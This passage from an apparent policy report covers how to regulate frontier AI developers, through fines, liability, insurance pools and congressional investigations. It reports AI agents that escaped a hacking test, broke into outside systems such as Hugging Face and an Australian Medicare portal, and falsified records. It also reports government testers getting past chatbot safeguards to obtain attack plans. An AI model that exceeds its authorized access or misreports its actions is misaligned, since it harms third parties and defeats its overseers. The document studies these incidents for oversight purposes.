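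The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary little reason to develop methods for technical assessment. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published, but could skip the technical assessment if it had published none. Congress should require the department to publish methods by a fixed date.

### Why a shutdown can't recall released weights

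Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run them on other computers and train away the safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. The same is true if someone steals the weights.

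The FRONTIER Act's orders would cover modified versions of a model and later models that developers trained largely on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and worked with them. Someone in another country with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The AI Kill Switch Act initially covers only companies that provide a system through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a developer that only gave its weights away.

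A government could still ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. That would make the model harder for most people to use, but a determined group with its own hardware could still run the copy it already had. As the R Street Institute argues about export controls on software, enforcement depends on physical points that the government can watch, and copies of a file pass through few of them.

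For a model with published weights, the only reliable time to intervene is before publication. An emergency order could block publication if officials knew about the danger and the release date in time. A rule requiring permission to publish would not depend on officials knowing either.

### Permission in advance

A licence could cover a single model, while a charter would cover the whole company. Licensing a model would resemble drug approval, which requires a company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. American banks need a charter to operate, and to get one they must satisfy a regulator that they have competent managers, enough capital and a sound plan. The regulator then supervises them and can revoke the charter. Democrats are divided on both ideas for AI, and their proposals include a bank-style federal charter, according to the National Law Review.

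In July, a licence to release a model would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. A charter, however, could have required OpenAI to keep dangerous tests off the internet and to get an examiner's approval before restarting a test in which agents had escaped. An examiner with a veto might have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests after the outage on 4 July, but only if the examiner had recognized the outage as a warning.

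Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill:

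- speeding up AI research and development
- getting into secured systems without authorization
- continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down

OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without authorization in July, and AI models already help write the code for their successors. The ban could therefore cover models already on sale if any one of these abilities is enough to trigger it. If a model needs all of them, a developer could build one that has all but one of the abilities and still comply.

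The pause would have stopped the July test if "advanced" development included work on OpenAI's prototype. But it would end once the agency existed, even if the agency was not ready to judge a model. If Congress then failed to fund the agency properly, development could resume with little more supervision than before. Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until certain safeguards are in place. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

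The best argument for requiring permission in advance is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the information. To get a licence, the company must show that its precautions work, and the model is held back if the evidence is unclear. With an emergency order, officials must discover a danger inside the company and prove it while the model keeps running. Requiring permission can also prevent irreversible harm, such as the spread of published weights.

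The case against licensing is strongest where nobody knows how to test for the danger. If the tests are as inconclusive as Anthropic's quick biology tests, an agency would have to refuse almost everything, approve models on weak evidence, or wait for long trials while newer models arrived. Reason blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. Large companies can withstand delays and pay lawyers more easily than small ones can, so a licence requirement may protect the firms it is supposed to control. Approval can also become a bargaining tool. In June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump had signed an order that expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Anthropic made several promises to the government before the requirement ended.

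These objections are much weaker for a short list of risky steps than for every new model or update. Publishing the weights of a model near the frontier is a good candidate for the list, since no later order can undo it. So is restarting a hacking test after agents have escaped from it. Both are rare enough for a small agency to examine properly, and a developer could usually wait a few weeks for an answer without losing its business. For ordinary releases over the internet, where the company can switch the model off, emergency orders with quick review by a judge would do less damage when officials were wrong.

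## Fines, liability and insurance

A company is more likely to obey a licence condition or an emergency order if disobeying costs more than complying. Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums can make carelessness expensive without requiring officials to run the company.

### When a fine deters

In the standard economic model, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

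Suppose Northmoor now has $65 billion in yearly revenue. A rule requires it to finish a safety test before releasing a model, and the test would delay the release by 30 days. The delay would cost Northmoor 2% of its revenue for those 30 days, or about $107 million. If it skips the test, it has a 50% chance of being caught and having to pay the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Northmoor's fine | Expected cost at a 50% chance | More than $107 million? |
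|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1–3 million | $0.5–1.5 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), most duties | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | $300 million | $150 million | Yes |
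| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.95 billion | $975 million | Yes |

Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the two maximums in the FRONTIER Act and adds that wilfully breaching an emergency order would be a crime. The bill's ordinary fine would not deter Northmoor even if it were certain to get caught, because the fine would be $30 million and the gain $107 million. A longer violation would not change this, because Northmoor gains about $3.6 million for every day of delay it avoids, while the expected fine rises by only $0.5 million a day. It would have to break eight duties at once before the expected fines exceeded the gain.

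The same daily fine would deter a company with less than about $9 billion in revenue. Fixed fines therefore work worst against the largest developers, even though the bill gives them the most duties. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but they wouldn't need to here, since any fine above about a third of 1% of Northmoor's revenue would deter it. Congress could fix the problem by setting the maximum at the daily amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher.

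Large fines still depend on someone finding the violation. If the chance of getting caught fell to 5%, even the EU's maximum fine would have an expected cost of only $97.5 million, and Northmoor would skip the test. The chance could be that low for an internal test, given that no outsider is known to have heard about the 27 June alert at OpenAI. Auditors and inspectors make fines more effective by raising the chance of getting caught.

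A heavy fine can also discourage a company from admitting a breach it has found itself, because staying quiet is cheaper if nobody else is likely to notice. A large reduction in the fine for prompt reporting would help.

The calculation assumes a company cares only about money. Northmoor's managers might also worry about its reputation, its government contracts or their own prosecution. Criminal penalties have a separate advantage, because managers can leave shareholders to pay a fine but must serve a prison sentence themselves.

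### What a victim has to prove

A lawsuit can succeed even if the developer broke no AI statute. Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, is mostly state law. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so victims could still sue developers for negligence.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington where legal and technical experts considered who should pay for harm by AI agents. A negligence claim has four parts, and the Hugging Face attack shows which are difficult:

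1. *Duty.* The company must have owed the victim reasonable care. OpenAI could dispute how far it owed this to a stranger to its test.
2. *Breach.* The company must have failed to take reasonable precautions. Hugging Face could point to the alert on 27 June and to the protections that OpenAI left out of the test.
3. *Injury.* The law must recognize the harm. Hugging Face mostly lost staff time and money, and American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses.
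4. *Causation.* The failure must have caused the injury. OpenAI's own estimate, that monitoring software would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, would help Hugging Face here.

The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, avoids the third difficulty by letting victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. But it applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. The agents broke in without instructions to do so, and victims can't sue an agent, nor can courts fine or imprison one.

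The law firm Dickinson Wright argues that "the AI did it" is already a poor defence. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

These authorities prevent a company from blaming its software, but they don't establish that the company was at fault. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and the chatbot answered one wrongly. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did something to a company outside the test that nobody had asked them to do. In a negligence case, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented this. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and that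 would matter a great deal to the decision.

Victims can also claim that a model is a defective product, which focuses the case on the model's design rather than the company's intentions. Product liability may not cover OpenAI's prototype, because it generally applies to things a company sells or distributes.

Developers can pass some of the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but it can't bind an outsider like Hugging Face, which never agreed to it.

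### The lawsuits so far

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot's developer go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective.

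Two suits against OpenAI over its models' behaviour were pending when Dickinson Wright wrote about them on 9 November 2026. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case, pointing to its published technical report and the model it held back. Both laws generally require a private plaintiff to have suffered a loss, so the nonprofit may have to show how the attacks caused it a loss before a court considers OpenAI's conduct.

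Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and also Sam Altman personally, which puts more pressure on management than a claim against the company alone. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. It also wants to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe or offering it to minors in the state. If Florida won all of this, one state judge could impose something close to a licensing system on a national company. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack followed a week later.

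Lawsuits can bring out information even before a verdict. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a plaintiff could demand the internal messages that OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't read. But a claim reaches discovery only if it survives the first motions to dismiss, and companies often settle before the public sees much of the evidence.

### Damage that nobody can pay for

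Negligence law is weakest for the largest harms. If a terrorist used Northmoor's model to start an epidemic, victims would have to show that the terrorist would have failed without it, and Northmoor would blame the terrorist's deliberate crime. The panel that Keith covered saw similar problems when a user directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model.

Even if victims were certain to win in court, they might recover little of their losses, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose Northmoor could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but Northmoor's own expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the money for the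 public, but it would cost Northmoor's shareholders $150 million a year more than it saved them.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested closing this gap with punitive damages. Courts would add them in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. The idea suits near misses, but a judge would have to estimate how close the company had come to disaster, an estimate that IVOs would also struggle to make under the FRONTIER Act.

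Liability also works poorly for very small harms. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, according to Dickinson Wright, and many of them may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Other victims may not know whom to sue. RubyGems, a software registry, had to pause sign-ups in May 2026 after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Liability works best for harms between these extremes, when the victim has lost enough to sue, knows who caused the harm, and can expect the company to pay.

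### The CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Two proposals from October 2026 would make it easier to hold companies responsible for agents that nobody told to do harm.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is a discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to National Law Review, developers would be liable under federal law when an AI system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Victims could still sue under state law.

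On that description, Hugging Face might not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The agents broke into its servers, and a person who did the same would have acted unlawfully. But many offences depend on intent. Someone who deletes a hospital's files, for example, may have committed a crime or made a mistake. A court would have to either decide what an agent "intended" or ignore intent, and ignoring it could make developers liable for ordinary errors.

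Agents' written reasoning could provide some evidence, but a court couldn't take all of it at face value, because agents falsified records in July. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text. It should also settle the draft's scope, because Crowell & Moring describes the draft more narrowly, as a bill about hacking.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would extend the federal hacking law to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

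- *Operators* would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- *Developers* would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A case against OpenAI as developer would therefore depend on whether the reduced safeguards in its test were reasonable. The words "had reason to know" are valuable because without them a company could escape liability by declining to test its agents.

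The operator test is less clear, since an agent has no legal state of mind and can't be reckless in the usual sense. Hawley explained it better in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that wording, it is the user who must be reckless.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard when people can't watch every agent. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents now often act too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Judges could look to published technical standards, but few exist.

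Murphy says the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". Prosecutors would still have to prove each executive's own state of mind, and the experts on Keith's panel warned against presuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law. The bill is also too narrow to help the victims of an epidemic. The CLAIM Act might help them if its final text covered more than hacking.

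Older proposals would treat AI more like other products. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Victims could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings or broken warranties. A business that only used the system could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). When the developer can pay, this would put the cost on the company best able to change the design.

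Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes further in some ways. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would stop developers from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability. If a developer and a business user both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either one. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that bills like the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The effect would depend heavily on whether courts demanded reasonable care or made developers pay for every harm.

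None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

### How an insurer could oversee a developer

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to prevent one. It can influence a developer in three ways.

An insurer can charge less for safer conduct. Suppose Northmoor wants $500 million of cover, and the insurer sees a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year and must charge more than that. If keeping hacking tests off the internet would halve the chance, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $5 million.

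An insurer can set conditions, such as requiring Northmoor to suspend any test in which an agent escapes. If Northmoor ignored the condition, the insurer could refuse to pay. The insurer can also send engineers to inspect the company before renewing the policy. As Weil argues, an insurer loses money if it is too lenient.

That incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an epidemic costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It will watch more closely for accidents like the one at Hugging Face than for the catastrophes that most frontier bills address. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it.

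Insurers also need to know when courts will make a developer pay. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only government can supply. Even with clear rules, pricing would be difficult because insurers normally rely on years of past claims, and frontier AI has few. Keith's panel added that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. A single flaw could lead to thousands of claims in the same week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

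### What insurers have done since 2025

Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude liabilities linked to AI from their ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

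These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which may have assumed their existing policies covered it. They could still put pressure on developers, because customers without insurance have good reason to demand a safer model or a promise of compensation, but insurers also stop inspecting the risks they exclude.

Developers have struggled to buy large amounts of insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Most US frontier AI bills set the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident at $1 billion, more than three times the higher figure.

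Other insurers see a market for AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, comes closer to private oversight because it combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. National Law Review now suggests that companies may benefit from following AIUC-1. These products deal with commercial mishaps, such as an agent giving a customer wrong information, and do not yet insure a frontier developer against an epidemic.

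### The nuclear insurance pool

The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of cover in the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Keith's panel discussed as a model for AI. The system for large reactors now has three layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of cover for each site from a pool of private insurers.
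2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor failed. This raises the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. Operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation.

The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at its rivals' plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up their own body, which inspects and rates plants.

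Five frontier developers could copy this arrangement. After a first layer of $500 million, each would have to promise about $3.1 billion to bring the total to $16 billion. That is less than a company that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI in an average year. Each developer would then have good reason to ask whether the others kept dangerous tests off the internet. Congress might need to adjust competition law so that the developers could share what they learned.

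The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other respects. An accident at one reactor doesn't usually damage reactors elsewhere, but a flaw shared by several AI models could bring claims against every member of the pool at once. A $16 billion pool would cover less than 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion epidemic. The cap on nuclear liability leaves the public to bear any losses above it, and a similar cap for AI would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

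Nuclear insurers also work alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. AI insurers would need such a regulator even more, because they have less experience and fewer past claims to learn from. Required insurance would still be useful for accidents costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because it would guarantee some compensation and bring in inspectors who lose money if they miss something.

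### Are safe harbors worth it?

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. The protection is weakest in California's SB 813, which treats an audit only as evidence. Ohio's version is stronger because it creates a presumption that the company took reasonable care. Ball's proposal is the strongest and would give companies near-immunity for their customers' misuse.

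The case for a safe harbor is that even careful companies can lose lawsuits, because after an accident a jury may find almost any precaution inadequate. On this view, a developer that spends millions on outside verification should get some legal protection in return, and the promise of protection could persuade companies to get audits that no law yet requires. Ball wants developers to meet a higher standard of care in exchange. His safe harbor would not cover claims under consumer-protection law, so a state could still sue over misleading claims about safety.

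A safe harbor with a weak standard can leave the public worse off than no safe harbor at all. Suppose Northmoor can buy a basic filter for $20 million a year and a better one for another $40 million, and the better one would prevent an extra $100 million in expected damage. If victims could sue and win, Northmoor would buy both. If the basic filter alone earned it full immunity, Northmoor would buy only that one, because the better filter would not reduce its liability any further.

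Liability protection can also hide evidence. If a certificate lets a court dismiss a case early, the plaintiff may never reach discovery, so nobody outside the company would see the messages that show whether the certificate was deserved. Insurers also have little reason to inspect for harms that nobody can sue over.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, raises a more basic doubt in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He argues that private governance of this kind mostly acts after harm has occurred, and that fear of a lawsuit may not restrain developers who expect their next model to transform the world and make them enormously rich. He also argues that the scheme depends on developers continuing to fear liability, because if lawmakers made the law fairer to responsible developers, fewer of them would accept private oversight in exchange for protection from it.

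Leicht's point about motives is an argument against relying on liability at all, as well as against safe harbors. It's probably too pessimistic about companies that must satisfy investors, lenders and business customers, but it is another reason to keep inspections and emergency powers that work before anyone is hurt.

A limited safe harbor could keep most of the benefit. Ohio's presumption is a better starting point than immunity because a victim can still try to prove that the developer was careless. Developers should get the protection only through an adequacy assessment, not a compliance audit. A developer should lose the presumption if it withheld information from its assessor or ignored a warning. Under those terms, a certificate would not have helped OpenAI defend its decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

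## Legislative inquiries, investigations and whistleblowers

In a lawsuit, a developer may not have to hand over internal messages until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. A congressional committee can demand them sooner, and without accusing anyone of breaking the law, as long as its inquiry concerns something Congress could legislate on. But many of the questions members of Congress sent to AI developers in 2026 came from the minority party, which couldn't force anyone to answer.

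### What Congress can demand

Most inquiries begin with a letter, which any member of Congress can send and a company can ignore. A letter from a committee chair is harder to ignore because a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, may follow. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. Members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains.

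If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt. Contempt of Congress carries up to a year in prison. Former Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months in 2024 for ignoring House subpoenas. But federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, so until January 2029 a Democratic committee would depend on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. The chamber could instead ask a court to order compliance, which can take months or years.

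A committee can also refer other suspected crimes, including false answers, to prosecutors. Lying in a committee investigation is a federal crime even when the witness isn't under oath. That law probably doesn't cover false replies to members who write on their own initiative, so a company takes less legal risk in answering those members carelessly.

Congress also controls federal spending, so it could, for instance, forbid agencies to buy models from a developer that refuses to report incidents. Unlike a subpoena, this takes an act of Congress, but the ban could go in a bill that keeps the government open, which a president is less likely to veto. Committees issue written instructions to agencies alongside spending bills. These usually have no legal force, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committees decide their next budget.

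| Method | Can it compel a developer to answer? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from minority members | No | Bad publicity |
| Letter from a committee chair | No | The committee may issue a subpoena |
| Committee subpoena | Yes | A contempt vote, then prosecution or a civil lawsuit |
| Covert test by Congress's audit agency | No, but investigators can pose as customers | The developer can't refuse a test it doesn't know about |
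| Federal Trade Commission demand | Yes | The commission asks a court to enforce it |

### Letters about the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 24 August. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), they complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its boundaries without permission. A separate letter asked Anthropic why its testing partner had failed to detect its models' break-ins.

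Casar and other Democrats also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to schedule hearings with the chief executives. Two days later, neither Altman nor Amodei had publicly responded to the letters, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, two days after the Democrats' deadline. The report answered some of their questions, including when staff first saw warnings, but OpenAI was already investigating the attack, so the letter may have made no difference. A partial answer to the question about unauthorized actions emerged only in November, when California, whose investigators had a subpoena, alleged in its complaint more than 80 losses of control during testing.

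Senator Josh Hawley was better placed than the House Democrats because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he opened an investigation into OpenAI. He asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October and to provide records of how it handled rogue AI activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He objected that OpenAI had redacted important details and that METR and Redwood could not query the internal model, which was involved in 95% of the attack activity.

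Hawley also claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the outside investigators did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report gives his claim more support, because it describes the alert on 27 June and the advice to let the test run. The report doesn't establish what senior managers knew, but a subpoena for internal messages could.

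OpenAI replied publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. Hawley's letter put his criticisms on record but added little about the attack to what OpenAI and the outside investigators had already published. On 1 October, the day answers to his letter were due, he announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide whether to continue the investigation.

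House Democrats meanwhile began asking about incidents in general. Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee gave the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI until 2 October to supply a complete inventory of their models' attempts to reach outside systems. On 29 October Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, announced that Democratic committee leaders had also asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Targeted News Service carried the announcement.

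That is faster than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act and much faster than California's 15 days, but the companies had no duty to comply. The request revealed no new incident. It could become more effective in January, because a committee with subpoena power could demand a company's internal incident log and compare it with what the company had reported.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government in September. A hearing followed in October.

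The main facts were public before the hearing. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that Gottheimer, Lieu and Foushee had already cited the case in their letter to the five companies, writing that the agent reached confidential data and that OpenAI did not give timely notice.

With better monitoring, OpenAI might have discovered the access sooner. Once it knew, it only had to tell the government. A hearing is a good way to investigate the delay between discovering the access and reporting it, because legislators can ask the company when it discovered the access, ask officials when they were told, and compare the answers. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive who stayed in California.

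Existing reporting laws fit this case badly. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organization that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report to the state, since nobody was hurt, and it has developers report to a state agency rather than to the victim. A short deadline for notifying the owner of any system an agent has entered would help more than a faster report to a regulator in another country.

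### What the new committee chairs plan

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From 3 January 2027 they will run the committees and decide which witnesses to call. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how much paper the subpoenas would need.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, says one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. While still in the minority, she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to test AI products, and the results give her new evidence to discuss.

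In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used two to plan an attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or otherwise activated safeguards, but the investigators got past these and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

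GAO's report, released on 18 November, gave the public evidence that did not depend on a developer's consent. The report has limits, which GAO partly acknowledged. GAO ran too few trials to compare the products, and the information from the AI made up only part of each plan. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, OpenAI responded that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the safeguards had improved considerably since. GAO could check that claim by repeating the test, but it could not use the same method on a prototype that a company never offers to customers.

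Senator Maria Cantwell, who is positioned to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review. Hearings could help her write the new law her plan requires. For instance, if her committee obtained the records of several near misses, it could test a draft definition of an incident against each one.

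AI safety will have to compete with other subjects for the committees' time. Many of the promises that *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected in late November concern Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's chip exports to China. Huang answered questions in one private and one public session in the first week of December, while Republicans still controlled both chambers. Congress can evidently bring in a chief executive within weeks when leaders of both parties want it to.

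### The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony without waiting for Congress. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

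The FTC normally keeps investigative material confidential during an investigation, and little beyond the investigation's existence has become public. The agency could act if a developer had misled customers about its safety precautions. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices, but it can seek an order requiring changes, and a company that breaks the order faces penalties. The FTC's chairman belongs to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump, so critics have reason to ask whether the agency would pursue a company the president wanted to protect.

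State attorneys general obtained more specific promises from OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it had to satisfy Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. The main ones on safety and control were:

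1. The nonprofit appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
2. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
3. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
4. OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

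There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI has kept these promises. The committee still operates, and it is due to receive Transluce's unredacted report on OpenAI's safety tests. But outsiders don't know whether it heard about the alert on 27 June or had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its power to halt a release would not have applied to the July test, but the committee might have helped by requiring safeguards if someone had told it of the danger in time.

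Bonta could ask for the committee's minutes, which would show what it knew and whether it had ever overruled management. I think he and Jennings should publish a yearly statement on compliance, with confidential details removed. They were able to get these conditions because OpenAI needed their cooperation. They have no similar leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta, which were never nonprofits.

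### How employees bring information out

An investigator has to know what to ask for. An employee who saw the 27 June alert could give a committee its date and the name of the system that recorded it, and the committee could then demand that record. Without such help, the committee may have to make a broad request, which the company can answer with thousands of documents that reveal little.

Former employees have revealed information that companies kept quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the requirement, released former staff from it and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. Two months later The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had stolen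 details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum in 2023. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public.

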